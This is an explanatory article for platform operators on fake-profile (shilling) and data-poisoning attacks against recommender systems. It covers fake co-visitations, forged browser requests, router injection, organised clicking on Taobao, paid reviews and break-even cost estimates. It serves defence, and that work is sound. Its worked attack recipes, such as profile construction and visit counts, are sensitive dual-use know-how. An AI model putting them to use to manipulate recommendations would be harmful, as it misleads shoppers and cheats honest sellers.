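# Defending Recommender Systems against Fake Profiles: When to Start and What to Do

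## How recommender systems learn from users, and how fake profiles exploit this

A recommender system is software that picks or orders items (products, videos, songs, posts) for each user. Shops use one to fill the row of suggestions beneath a product, and video sites use one to choose what plays next. Some recommenders use descriptions of the items, for instance by matching the words of an article to those of articles a reader liked before. Most commercial systems also use collaborative filtering, which bases recommendations on the recorded behaviour of many users. An account's profile is the record of everything it has rated, clicked, watched or bought.

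On most services, anyone can add a profile by opening an account. A seller who wants more recommendations for a product can open a batch of accounts and fill them with invented ratings or views. Researchers call this profile injection, or shilling, and consider it a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. The attacker tries to make the system recommend a particular item, called the target item, more often in a promotion attack and less often in a demotion attack, which is typically aimed at a competitor's product. Older papers call these "push" and "nuke" attacks.

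Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) point out in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that in most information systems, an unknown outsider who can change how the system behaves has already succeeded in attacking it. A recommender, however, is designed to change its behaviour in response to outsiders' choices. Its operator therefore cannot simply block outside input, and has to work out which of it is false.

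### Predicting a rating from similar users

Automated collaborative filtering goes back to a tool that *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described for Usenet, a network of more than 8,000 discussion groups at the time. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. Servers compared the ratings and predicted how much each reader would like articles they had not opened, on the assumption that people who had agreed before would probably agree again.

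Readers could use pseudonyms, and a pseudonymous rating helped the predictions as much as a signed one, because the calculation requires only that ratings from one account stay linked. The method also needs many users. An earlier pilot at a Schlumberger research laboratory suggested that seven people were too few to get the full benefit. So from the start the method suited a large group of strangers who did not have to prove who they were, and those conditions also suit shills.

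The classic version, user-based nearest neighbours, begins by giving every other user a weight for similarity to the user in question. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. The software takes the items that both people have rated, expresses each rating as a distance above or below that person's own average, and computes how closely the two sets of distances rise and fall together. A weight of 1 means perfect agreement. The software then keeps the most similar users who have rated the item and ignores the rest. Both Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, and Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, kept 20 neighbours and dropped anybody whose weight fell below 0.1. The prediction follows from this formula:

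predicted rating = user's own mean + Σ [weight × (neighbour's rating of the item − neighbour's own mean)] ÷ Σ |weight|

The sums run over the neighbours. Subtracting each neighbour's mean rating corrects for some people rating more generously than others. A 4 is high praise from somebody who averages 2.5 but lukewarm from somebody who averages 4.5.

In an example with invented numbers, a user's ratings average 3.5, and three genuine neighbours have rated the target item. An attacker then adds two fake profiles, each with a mean rating of 3.6. Each gives the target item the top rating of 5, which is 1.4 above the profile's mean.

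| Neighbour | Weight | Distance from own mean | Weight × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine A | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.80 |
| Genuine B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine C | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| Fake 1 | 0.7 | +1.4 | +0.98 |
| Fake 2 | 0.7 | +1.4 | +0.98 |

Before the attack, the products add up to −1.00 and the weights to 1.8, so the prediction is 3.5 − 0.56 = 2.94. With the fake profiles, the products add up to +0.96 and the weights to 3.2, so the prediction is 3.5 + 0.30 = 3.80. An item that this user would probably have disliked now looks like a fairly good choice. No genuine rating has changed, and genuine neighbour A still carries more weight than either fake. The fakes shift the prediction this far because both give strong ratings in the same direction, while the real neighbours' ratings are mild or neutral.

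If the same two profiles gave the target item a 1 instead, each rating would be 2.6 below its profile's mean, and the prediction would fall to 2.05. This would be a demotion attack, but a pointless one here, because an item with a predicted rating of 2.94 was already unlikely to be on this user's list.

In a system that keeps only 20 neighbours, fake profiles can also displace real ones. Burke and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 1. Alice is looking for a book, and the real user most like her gave Eve's book 0. Eve, who wrote the book, inserts five fake profiles, one of which copies Alice's ratings exactly and gives the book 1. That profile becomes Alice's nearest neighbour, and the prediction changes from 0 to 1. Averaging over the three nearest neighbours would not prevent this, because two of them are now Eve's profiles. Eve needs to see real profiles to copy them this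 closely, and Burke and colleagues doubt that a real attacker could be so accurate. The textbook attacks described below use less information to create profiles that are similar enough to those of real users.

### Counting what people view together

Many services have few ratings but many visits, so they count visits. A co-visitation occurs when a user views two items in the same session. The system counts the visits to each item and the joint visits to each pair, and uses these counts to fill lists such as "people who viewed this also viewed". Companies have long used this approach. Amazon developed item-to-item collaborative filtering in 1998, and YouTube later switched to a version of it. *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, a 2011 blog post, reported the switch based on *The YouTube video recommendation system*, a 2010 paper by Google engineers Davidson, Liebald and colleagues.

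Yang and Gong (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, set out the calculation that they attribute to YouTube's design of that period:

similarity of i and j = joint visits to i and j ÷ (visits to i × visits to j)

When a user opens item i, the site lists the items most similar to it. The division keeps the same few hits from appearing on every list, since a hit shares some visitors with almost every item.

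It also favours items with few visits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that item i has 10,000 visits. It shares 500 joint visits with an item that has 5,000 visits, which gives 500 ÷ (10,000 × 5,000) = 0.00001. It shares only 20 joint visits with an obscure item that has 100 visits, which gives 20 ÷ (10,000 × 100) = 0.00002. The obscure item ranks higher despite having a twenty-fifth as many joint visits. In the extreme case, an item opened only once, in the same session as item i, scores 1 ÷ (10,000 × 1) = 0.0001, ten times as much as the item with 500 joint visits.

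That is why such systems have a minimum-popularity rule, which keeps an item off the lists until its visits pass a threshold. The rule is useful even without an attacker, because a handful of visits mostly reflects chance. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, a demonstration from Google Research, reports that methods that count joint viewing work very well when both videos are relatively popular, because many people must watch the two in sequence before the system can relate them.

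The rule only increases the number of visits an attacker has to produce. With a threshold of 500, the figure in Yang and Gong's simulations, the attacker needs 500 visits instead of one. A new item whose 500 visits all came in sessions with item i would score 500 ÷ (10,500 × 500), still close to 0.0001 and far ahead of both honest items. Visits from people who never log in can also count, so the attacker may not need accounts.

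The ranking depends on the exact form of the division. Yang and Gong attribute to Amazon a formula that divides by the square root of the product. With the numbers above, the popular item then scores 0.071, the obscure one 0.02 and the item with a single visit 0.01, which reverses the order. Such a system still learns from fake joint visits, but a few of them no longer outrank hundreds of real ones.

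False links can also affect recommendations beyond the page where the attacker planted them. In the YouTube design that Yang and Gong describe, the system built a user's recommendations by collecting the related videos of every video in the user's history, then adding the videos related to those it had just collected. A target video that got onto the related list of one widely watched video could therefore become a candidate for many people's recommendations.

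In a system based on joint visits, an attacker cannot demote an item directly, because a visit, unlike a rating, cannot be negative, and past joint visits cannot be removed. Instead, the attacker promotes the items ranked just below the target until they pass it and push it off the list. An operator who sees several mid-ranked items rise together may be seeing an attack on another item ranked near them.

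### Learned models and the same behaviour data

Many services now use models that learn their own rules instead of these formulas. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded ratings closely. Neural recommenders replace the multiplying and adding with a more flexible function. Generative recommenders, which large short-video platforms have begun to use, turn each item into a short code and predict the next code in a user's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. All of these models learn from recorded behaviour without distinguishing fake from real. If enough profiles treat the target item and a well-loved film alike, the model learns to associate the two.

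*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that generative recommenders are also vulnerable to fake profiles. Injected histories amounting to under 1% of the training data were enough to promote chosen items. In one set of Amazon product data, fake histories of random items ending in the target item raised the share of test histories for which the target made the top ten by only 0.1 percentage points. When the fake histories placed a popular item directly before the target, the share rose by 43.3 points. The same method raised it by 9.8 points on a short-video dataset. Every test history ended with that popular item, so these gains were measured only among the users the attacker was targeting. The experiments used public datasets and no live service. *IndirectAD* (2025) also uses an intermediate item to link users to the target, and needs fewer fake profiles than direct promotion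 does. In both cases the attacker plants an association between two items, as a fake co-visitation does.

### What a fake profile contains

A textbook fake profile has up to three parts. The first is the target item, which the attacker gives the highest possible rating to promote it or the lowest to demote it. The second is a set of filler items, rated only to make the profile resemble a real user's. Some attackers also rate a few chosen items, usually popular ones, to make the profile similar to those of the users they want to reach.

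Filler ratings make a fake profile look genuine, and they also give it influence. Practical systems give less weight to the similarity between two users who have few rated items in common, because agreement on two films is weak evidence of shared taste. A profile that rated only the target item would have no overlap with anybody and so no influence under the user-based formula. Lam and Riedl avoided this problem in their test on MovieLens film ratings by having every fake user rate every film in the system. They were not trying to hide the profiles, but an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to choose between long profiles, which carry more weight and take more work, and short ones.

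Four types of profile appear often in the literature. They differ in how the attacker fills the second and third parts, and therefore in what the attacker must learn beforehand.

| Type | Filler items | Chosen items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random ratings around the average of all ratings in the system | None | The overall average |
| Average | Ratings around each item's own average | None | The average rating of each filler item |
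| Bandwagon | Random ratings, as in the random type | Bestsellers, with the top rating | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Low ratings worked best in tests | Favourites of one group of users, with the top rating | A few items that the group likes |

Random profiles are easy to build but fairly weak, because their ratings look plausible overall but don't match any particular user's taste. Average profiles work much better against the user-based method, because a profile whose ratings follow general opinion correlates with a great many users. Building them requires knowing the average rating of each item they rate, which many sites display beside the item. Mobasher and colleagues report that an average attack against user-based filtering can succeed with ratings for only a small subset of the items.

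Bandwagon profiles require even less knowledge, yet in tests by Mobasher and colleagues they did nearly as well as average profiles. A small number of bestsellers collect most of the ratings in any shop, so a profile that contains them overlaps with nearly every user's profile, and anyone can find out what the bestsellers are. Hiding the average ratings would therefore annoy honest users and barely hinder an attacker.

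The segment type came out of an attempt to beat item-based filtering, which compares items instead of users. Two items are similar if the same people rate both above or both below their own averages. The system predicts a user's rating of an item as a weighted average of that user's ratings of similar items. Early tests suggested that item-based filtering was much safer than comparing users. An attacker can choose every rating in a fake user's profile but only some of an item's ratings, because the genuine ones remain. Average profiles do especially poorly because they give every item a roughly typical rating and tie the target to none of them.

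Mobasher and colleagues got around this by concentrating on one audience, which they defined as users who had given a 4 or a 5 to at least three of five horror films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Their fake profiles gave the highest rating to the target and to films from this set, and the lowest rating to other films. Because the target and the horror films were rated far above the average in every fake profile, the formula treated them as similar. The genuine fans' own high ratings for horror then moved the target higher in their recommendations. The attack had some effect on users in general and a much larger one on the horror fans. A looser audience, defined by only two liked films in common, was still strongly affected.

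An attacker with something to sell will often prefer this narrow result to a broad one. Mobasher and colleagues give the example of a children's fantasy author, who would rather reach Harry Potter readers than readers of gardening books. The narrow result is also worse for the operator, because an average over all users dilutes a change that falls mainly on one group.

These four types date from a period when researchers treated a profile as a row of ratings. Many recommenders now also use data such as written reviews and user attributes, and newer attacks fake these too. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) adds written reviews to the ratings, both to make a profile more believable and to persuade the people who read them. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) generates user attributes along with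 the ratings, for systems that learn from both. The extra data gives a defender more to check, but it also gives an attacker who can generate it convincingly more ways to resemble a real customer. The older types are still useful for testing, because a system that fails against them has little chance against newer ones.

### What profile injection is not

Several other things can push an item up the lists, and they call for different responses. In paid placement, which Lam and Riedl mention in passing, a company pays the operator to place its items high on the recommendation lists. The operator knows about this, and the behaviour data stay accurate. Whether users should know too is a question of disclosure, which a detection system can't help with.

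Account theft is a conventional security breach. Lam and Riedl exclude password cracking, hacking and bribery from shilling, which they restrict to new users and the ratings those users make. A stolen account has a real owner and a real history, so deleting the whole profile, as one naturally would with a fake, would harm the victim. A related attack forges web requests to plant items in a real person's browsing history, so that the system recommends the target item to that one person. Yang and Gong note that this is hard to do at scale, whereas fake joint visits change the lists that everybody sees.

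Honest enthusiasm is the hardest to separate from fake activity because the two can look the same in the data. When a band's fans all play a new song on the day of its release, the system receives a burst of similar activity on one item, some of it from new accounts. Treating this activity as fake would be a false positive, which is a genuine account or interaction that the operator wrongly treats as fake. An account run by a real person can still be fake. Lam and Riedl count both people and software as possible shills, so workers who open accounts to praise products they have never used would qualify. Ratings that a seller requests from real customers are genuine, as long as the customers are free to give bad ones.

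## Which attacks to expect on a running platform

An operator can draw up a list of threats from experiments in which researchers attacked live services and from campaigns that sellers and their helpers ran for profit. Researchers know exactly which visits they faked, so they can measure an attack's effect, but their success doesn't prove that anyone else would attempt it. Real campaigns are evidence of what people do attempt, though outsiders seldom learn how much those campaigns changed the recommendations. Companies rarely publish data on attacks for fear of helping attackers, according to Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, the summary of a 2025 podcast episode.

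### Fake joint visits on five sites

Yang and Gong, whose account of joint-visit counting appears above, also ran a field test on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site, they picked 40 target items at random and tried to get 20 onto the related lists of other items and push the other 20 off such lists. They spent about a week estimating the numbers that the sites did not show, then used one computer to repeatedly open pairs of pages in the same browser session for three weeks.

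On YouTube, the attackers kept to about 2,400 fake joint visits every twelve hours. By the end, each promoted video appeared on average in the related lists of more than 200 other videos. Over half of the lists they tried to change, for promotion or demotion, changed as intended. Demotion took more fake visits because several other videos have to overtake the target before it drops off a list.

The 200 lists belonged to videos with modest audiences, between 500 and 10,000 views each, because more popular videos required more fake visits than the researchers' computer could make. For each target, the videos they reached had a little over 600,000 views in total, or roughly 3,000 each. These were past views of those videos, so the total gives an idea of the target's likely exposure but doesn't measure how many people saw the target or clicked on it.

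Several features of the sites made the attacks easier. YouTube displayed every video's view count and related list, so the researchers could work out which lists they could alter and how many visits each would take. The lists reflected fake visits after 24 to 48 hours, soon enough for the researchers to abandon failing attempts and start others. None of the five sites interrupted the visits with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. The researchers also disguised where their traffic came from.

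A smaller experiment tested YouTube's personal recommendations. The researchers registered 25 accounts to act as victims. Each account watched up to 100 random videos and liked some of them or subscribed to their channels. The researchers then faked joint visits to a target video and the videos on the accounts' public lists of likes and subscriptions. The more visits they faked, the more accounts had the target in their top ten recommendations. The attack needed only the public lists, not access to the victims' accounts.

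The other four sites reacted less uniformly.

| Site | Result | What limited the attack |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | Fewer lists changed than on YouTube, and a smaller share of the attempts worked | eBay hid view counts and gave far more weight to visits from registered users |
| Amazon | The attack worked on some slow-selling products | Products that sold more than about five times in a period switched to a list based on purchases |
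| Yelp | Each promoted restaurant reached more than 20 lists on average | Lists had only three places and stayed within one city, and some entries never moved |
| LinkedIn | Each promoted person reached about 15 more lists on average | Accounts required full personal details, so the researchers used five real ones |

Amazon's switch is useful to anyone choosing which user behaviour a recommendation list should learn from. Yang and Gong did not try to fake purchases, because they would have had to buy the products. On eBay, anonymous visits counted for so little that they registered ten accounts by hand. Both sites relied on behaviour that is harder to fake than a page view, which made the attack slower or narrower but did not stop it. Yang and Gong suspected that the Yelp entries they could not displace were paid placements, which no number of visits would move.

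The experiments date from 2017 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how these sites behave now. Google engineers had described a neural recommender for YouTube by then, and Yang and Gong did not know whether their attack would work against it. The results are most relevant to other operators whose systems still build recommendation lists by counting how often items are viewed together.

### Showing view counts as ranges

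Exact view counts help an attacker decide how many fake visits to make to a video. Without them, the attacker may overestimate the video's popularity and waste visits, or underestimate it and stop too soon. Yang and Gong therefore proposed that sites show popularity as a range. With ranges 2,000 views wide, a site would show 4,310 views as "4,000+", so viewers would still know roughly how popular the video is.

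The researchers tested the idea on a simulated catalogue of 100,000 items. The attacker could make 5,000 fake joint visits, and guessed each item's popularity by drawing a random number from the displayed range. They measured how much the attack raised the chance that a random page visit would show the target among the first five related items. With ranges 2,000 wide, this gain fell by about 40%.

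That is a useful reduction for a small change to a page, but the test overstates the benefit in two ways. First, the items had between 100 and 20,000 visits, and the researchers' popularity curve would put about 95% of them below 2,000. Nearly every item would have carried the same label, which hides most of the information from honest visitors too. Second, the simulated attacker ignored other clues to popularity. In a separate simulation, the site hid popularity completely and the attacker estimated it from the number of reviews. The attack still had almost a third of the effect it had with full inside knowledge.

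An operator who has little use for exact counts can round them without losing anything. However, nobody tested rounding on a live site, and in the simulation well over half of the attack's effect remained. Yang and Gong also suggested, but did not test, using CAPTCHAs, giving registered users more weight, limiting how many joint visits one account can add to a pair of items, and looking for sudden joint visits to obscure items.

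### False activity in one person's history

An attacker who opens new accounts leaves them for the operator to find, but an attacker can also plant false activity in the histories of real users. *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) describes doing this on YouTube, Amazon and Google search. When a user opens a web page that the attacker controls, the page makes the user's browser send requests to the recommending service, which records them as the user's own views or searches.

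This is the forged-request attack mentioned above, which Yang and Gong consider hard to do at scale. Xing and colleagues disagree, because an attacker who gets the code onto a popular page reaches everyone who opens that page. Which view is right for a given service depends mostly on whether it still accepts requests that start on other websites.

New YouTube accounts had no resistance to the attack. Researchers planted views that favoured each of 100 popular channels in turn, then opened 114 other videos. Videos from the favoured channel appeared beside every one and filled both places YouTube then kept for personal suggestions. The attack worked just as well for a newly uploaded video, once volunteers had created about 65 joint viewings for it. One of the target videos took the top place beside 80 of the 114 videos.

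Real accounts were harder to manipulate. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a planted recommendation beside each of three videos they chose to watch. Among the ten volunteers who shared their histories, longer histories generally gave better protection, although one account with nearly 3,500 past viewings still showed a target almost 80% of the time. The sample is small, and the researchers promoted only one channel in this test.

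In this study, Amazon based its home-page lists on the user's most recently viewed products and latest search. About 78% of 3,200 best-selling products reached a test account's home page after the researchers planted a suitable view or search. The rate for gift cards was 5%, partly because Amazon favoured its own cards. Obscure products reached the home page less often than bestsellers because few other products had links to them that an attacker could use.

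Tests on Google search, which is not a typical recommender, separated the effects of short and long memory. When the planted searches worked through Google's memory of the last few queries, 44% of the pages already in the top ten results moved up, and 28% of those on the second and third pages of results reached the first. The effect lasted for four searches or ten minutes, whichever came first. Attacks through the user's whole history succeeded far less often, with 17% of first-page results moving up and under 1% of lower ones reaching the first page. But when the researchers added 60 unrelated searches to each of 100 such successes, 72% survived. Recommendations based on a user's last few actions are therefore easier to manipulate but recover quickly, while those based on a long history are harder to manipulate but recover slowly.

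The attack worked because the services accepted and recorded requests that started on other sites. This was partly deliberate, since a service learns more about its users by following them across the web. A service can refuse any request that lacks a token it issued itself, but it then loses the data it wanted to collect from other sites. YouTube's more specific fault was that it accepted a browser's report of a long viewing without comparing it with the time that had passed. Xing and colleagues expected that the services could close these particular gaps fairly easily. On any site, a recorded action is evidence of taste only if the server has checked that the action happened and that the user meant it.

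### Visits forced through Wi-Fi points and routers

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, examined a variant in which the attacker doesn't need their own web page. An attacker who controls a public Wi-Fi point, a router or a proxy server can alter any unencrypted web page that passes through it, so that the reader's browser opens chosen items on another site without the reader noticing. The visits reach that site even if it uses encryption. They look to its operator like activity by established users because they come from those users' browsers.

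The researchers used an automated program to make the fake joint visits, mostly over a week, without hijacking anyone. They tested the router only on their own accounts. For each target, they chose one similar item and checked whether the target appeared in that item's list. They ran the test once with anonymous visits, looking for a change that every visitor would see, and once with logged-in accounts, looking for a change in what those accounts were shown.

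| Site | Target appeared for every visitor | Target appeared for the logged-in account |
|---|---|---|
| 360's app market (Android apps, China) | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao (shopping, China) | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average across nine accounts |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The table shows how each recommender reacts to fake joint visits. The experiment did not determine how many browsers an attacker could force to make such visits, but that number has probably been falling as more of the web adopts encryption.

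Over half of the attempts on YouTube worked in Yang and Gong's field test, but only 7 in 100 worked in the later test by Zhang and colleagues. The two tests targeted very different videos. Yang and Gong chose videos with fewer than 10,000 views, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose videos that averaged 2.4 million, and their seven successes averaged about 76,000. YouTube may have become better at filtering false visits, as Zhang and colleagues thought possible, or the popular videos may have been too hard to manipulate. The Yelp results are hard to compare for the same reason. In the earlier test, the researchers used fake accounts and chose lists they expected the restaurants to get onto, and the restaurants reached more than 20 lists each. The later test used anonymous visits to restaurants that averaged about 257 reviews, and none of them reached a list.

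Popularity protected a video's public recommendation list, but it did little to protect the lists shown to an individual account. In the logged-in tests on YouTube, the videos whose lists changed were on average more popular than the sample as a whole. Likes and comments also had more effect than visits. When nine accounts liked and commented on both videos of a pair, 15 of 100 targets appeared in public lists, several of them beside very popular videos, compared with 7 in the test that used visits. Both counts are small, so the difference could partly be luck, but an operator who counts a like as stronger evidence than a view should expect attackers to exploit that.

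New users were again the easiest to mislead. Planting views in YouTube accounts changed the home page much more when the researchers had first cleared the viewing history. On Taobao, none of 50 planted targets reached the "You may like" list. The researchers concluded that Taobao was using that space for products it wanted to promote, so user activity, real or planted, had little effect on the list.

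Most of the successful attacks took effect quickly. Four of the seven public successes on YouTube appeared on the first day, as did nine of the fifteen on Taobao, and most of those on 360's app market took no more than two days. An operator who inspects the lists once a week would generally find such an attack only after it had taken effect.

### Organised clicking on Taobao

Sellers have used the same kind of false link in practice. In the fraud that researchers call "Ride Item's Coattails", a group of people click on popular products and on one poor-quality product, so that the recommender links them and recommends the poor product to the popular products' customers. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, described it as a new form of attack and knew of no earlier research on detecting it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023),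 in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, called it a common fraud on Taobao. Some of these researchers worked for Alibaba, Taobao's owner, and had access to its records.

Their Taobao data contained about 3.1 million links between customers and the products they had clicked on. Experts, working mainly by hand, had marked 0.62% of the links, about 19,000, as fraudulent. In a public dataset of 1.05 million links from a competition on the same fraud, the share was 2.86%, or about 30,000. Neither percentage measures how common the fraud is, because the experts had left most links unlabelled, including 96% of those in the Taobao data. The labels do show that groups were running this fraud on a live shopping site, but not how many extra recommendations or sales the sellers gained.

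This fraud is hard to detect from any single click, because popular products attract enormous numbers of genuine clicks and a fraudulent one looks the same. Fraudsters also click on things for their own reasons, so, as Yu and colleagues stress, not every link from a fraudster's account is fraudulent. The pattern becomes visible only when an analyst looks at the whole group, and labelling by hand is slow and expensive.

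The field test on Taobao, in which 15 of 50 targets reached a public list, does not provide a good estimate of the effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the list recommended only products from the same seller, so a seller could borrow popularity there only from other products in the same shop. Taobao would have to measure the effect on lists that mix sellers.

Yu and colleagues also tested their method on fake ratings by groups of invented accounts. They took records from two Bitcoin trading sites, where users rate one another's trustworthiness, and added simulated attackers. The results can help to judge a detector, but they are not evidence of what attackers do on a shopping site.

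### The trade in five-star reviews

Paid reviews involve many more sellers and have attracted regulators' attention. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), written for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a group that campaigns on competition policy, describes how sellers and local businesses give free products or commission in return for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps. They often recruit reviewers through social media, particularly Facebook, and some use brokers who coordinate people or software for them. The sellers range from overseas vendors of cheap goods to professional practices in Canada.

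Sellers post fake reviews to get a better average rating than their product or business has earned. Surveys that Osborne cites suggest that reviews weigh heavily in the decisions of about 70% of consumers, so a seller can profit even if no recommender uses the reviews. Fake reviews also affect recommendations when a system learns from ratings or review text, or ranks items by their average score. The operator has to deal with this damage even though it is a side effect for the seller.

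Sellers who give away products in exchange for praise can also corrupt purchase data. If the reviewer orders the product through the site, the site records a purchase by a real customer, perhaps alongside other purchases from the same week. Researchers could not manipulate lists of what people buy together because they would have had to pay for the goods, but these sellers already bear that cost. An operator should therefore not assume that purchase data are clean just because purchases cost money.

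Platforms forbid the practice, but Osborne says it survives because enforcement has gaps and brokers change their methods as detection improves. Much of the arranging also happens on other companies' services, where the shop or map operator can't see it. Whether platforms benefit financially from fake reviews is disputed. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving them up, but had made no finding against the company when the paper appeared.

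Honest sellers may start buying reviews too when a competitor's bought ratings put them at a disadvantage and complaining doesn't help. An operator who assumes attackers are criminal outsiders will overlook established merchants who recently started buying reviews because everyone else in their category had.

### Language models and generative recommenders

Recent research has mostly made fake profiles more convincing. Clumsy or repeated wording used to expose fake reviews, at least sometimes. With the methods from the 2025 work on generated reviews and on invented user attributes, both described above, an attacker can produce text and personal details that fit a profile's ratings. This makes it less useful to check reviews for careless wording and more important to check who posted them, when, and alongside which other accounts.

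Data Skeptic reports that attackers now use language models to write reviews that seem more authentic. This is plausible because such text now costs little to produce and many sellers already want it. But the claim does not come from the experiments of the researcher interviewed there, who tested detection methods against synthetic attacks on the MovieLens film ratings. An operator can reasonably plan for machine-written reviews now without knowing how common they are.

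The evidence is weaker for generative recommenders. *AlignPoison*, *IndirectAD* and the work on generated reviews and attributes all simulated attacks on public datasets. The researchers could add fake profiles to the training data without having to open accounts, avoid a platform's filters or wait for the next update. The results are best read as showing what the model would do if the fake profiles got in.

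Nevertheless, sellers on Taobao already use this method of linking the target to a popular item. A platform that replaces its joint-visit counts with such a model would be unwise to drop the checks it built for the old system.

### A list of threats by strength of evidence

An operator can rule out any attack in the table below that relies on a signal the system doesn't use. Of the remaining attacks, those observed in real campaigns deserve attention first, because someone is already prepared to run them.

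| Evidence | Attacker | Goal | Faked signal | Affected part of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in real campaigns | Seller with a group of paid clickers | Sell a poor product to a popular product's customers | Clicks on both products | Links between items, and recommendations built on them |
| Observed in real campaigns | Seller or local business, often with a broker | Raise an average rating | Five-star reviews, sometimes with a real order | Displayed ratings, and any model that learns from ratings, reviews or purchases |
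| Shown possible on live sites | Anyone with a computer and time | Get an item onto many related lists | Joint visits | Related lists, then personal recommendations drawn from them |
| Shown possible on live sites | Competitor | Push a rival's item off related lists | Joint visits to the items ranked below it | Related lists |
| Shown possible on live sites | Small group with accounts | Reach the lists of popular items | Likes and comments | Related lists |
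| Shown possible on live sites | Owner of a web page that users open | Reach those users individually | Views and searches in their histories | Personal recommendations and search results |
| Shown possible in part, on the researchers' own router and accounts | Someone who controls a router, proxy or Wi-Fi point | Reach its users, or change public lists through them | Visits from real users' browsers | Personal recommendations and related lists |
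| Simulated on public datasets | Attacker with a language model | Make fake profiles pass as customers | Reviews and user attributes that match the ratings | Models that learn from text, attributes and ratings |
| Simulated on public datasets | Attacker who can add whole histories | Make the target follow a popular item | Ordered viewing or purchase histories | Generative recommenders |

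## Working out when an attack pays

Sellers buy clicks and reviews because they expect to earn more than they spend. An operator can estimate when that is likely by doing the seller's sum:

daily gain = extra impressions × click rate × purchase rate × margin

cost = accounts + purchases or content + expected penalty

break-even time = cost ÷ daily gain

An impression is one appearance of the item on a user's screen. The margin is what the seller keeps from a sale after paying for the goods and any fees. The break-even time is the number of days the attack must keep working to recover its cost.

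Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack brings an item 3,000 extra impressions a day. Users click on 2% of them, and 5% of those 60 clicks lead to a purchase, giving three sales. At a margin of $10 per sale, the attacker gains $30 a day. The attack needs 200 fake accounts at $2 each.

| Situation | Cost | Daily gain | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts only | $400 | $30 | 13 days |
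| Each account must also make a purchase, at a net cost of $8 | $2,000 | $30 | 67 days |
| The same, with ten times the traffic | $2,000 | $300 | 7 days |

The last row assumes that 200 accounts are still enough on the busier site. If they are, the growth in traffic more than cancels the protection from the purchase rule.

An attack makes a profit if the time to undo it is longer than the break-even time. The time to undo is the number of days from the first fake interaction until its effect on recommendations is gone. If an operator in the first situation needs a month to undo an attack, the attacker makes a profit for more than two weeks. The operator can make the attack unprofitable by raising its cost or by undoing it sooner.

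### The price of accounts and reviews

Most large platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index that tracks these prices daily. Verifying one Amazon account cost an average of $0.12 worldwide. The average price across all platforms was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buying one requires photo identification.

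At $0.12 each, the 200 accounts in the example would cost $24, less than one day's gain. At the Japanese average price, they would cost $986, and the attack would take 33 days to break even. Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. An attacker who had to pay for the failures would spend nearly five times the list price per verified account with the worse provider. Even so, a phone check alone is a weak barrier in most countries, and it does nothing against attacks that need no accounts, such as Yang and Gong's anonymous visits.

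The price of fake activity depends heavily on its type. According to a 2022 study that the University of Cambridge cites, about ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post, which made a comment 450 times as expensive as a view. If a recommender counts one comment as worth only ten views, an attacker will buy views because they have more effect on the recommender for the same money.

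Reviews that need no purchase are also cheap. Global News' *True or false?* found sellers on social media offering 100 reviews for $180, or $1.80 each. Techlicious reported that an older undercover investigation by New York's attorney general found a going rate of $1 to $10 per review.

### What a purchase adds to the cost

On Amazon, sellers often pay for a review that follows a real order. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants joined private Facebook groups and found about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. The sellers refunded the reviewers' orders, and only about 15% of the products came with a bonus, which averaged $6.24, so the main expense was the product itself.

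The seller gets part of that money back, because Amazon passes on the price of the order minus its commission. What remains is:

cost of one fake review = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission) + any bonus

For products on which Amazon charges 8%, the items in brackets come to about 17.5% of the price. He and colleagues compare two products that both sell for $25.

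| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one fake review, without a bonus | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on one genuine sale | $8 | $3 |
| Extra genuine sales needed to repay the review | 2.4 | 8.1 |

Sellers of cheaply made goods need fewer extra sales to recover the cost of a review, because giving the product away costs them less and each sale earns them more. If production costs are about 37% of the price or lower, one extra sale covers the cost of the review. He et al. say that many cheap imported products have markups of roughly this size.

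These figures suggest that the $8 in the example is low for a $25 product. They also show that a purchase rule has the least effect on sellers who promote their own goods. An attacker who leaves a bad review on a rival's product has to pay the rival's full price, and any customers the rival loses may go to other sellers. For these reasons, He and colleagues thought fake negative reviews were unlikely in this market.

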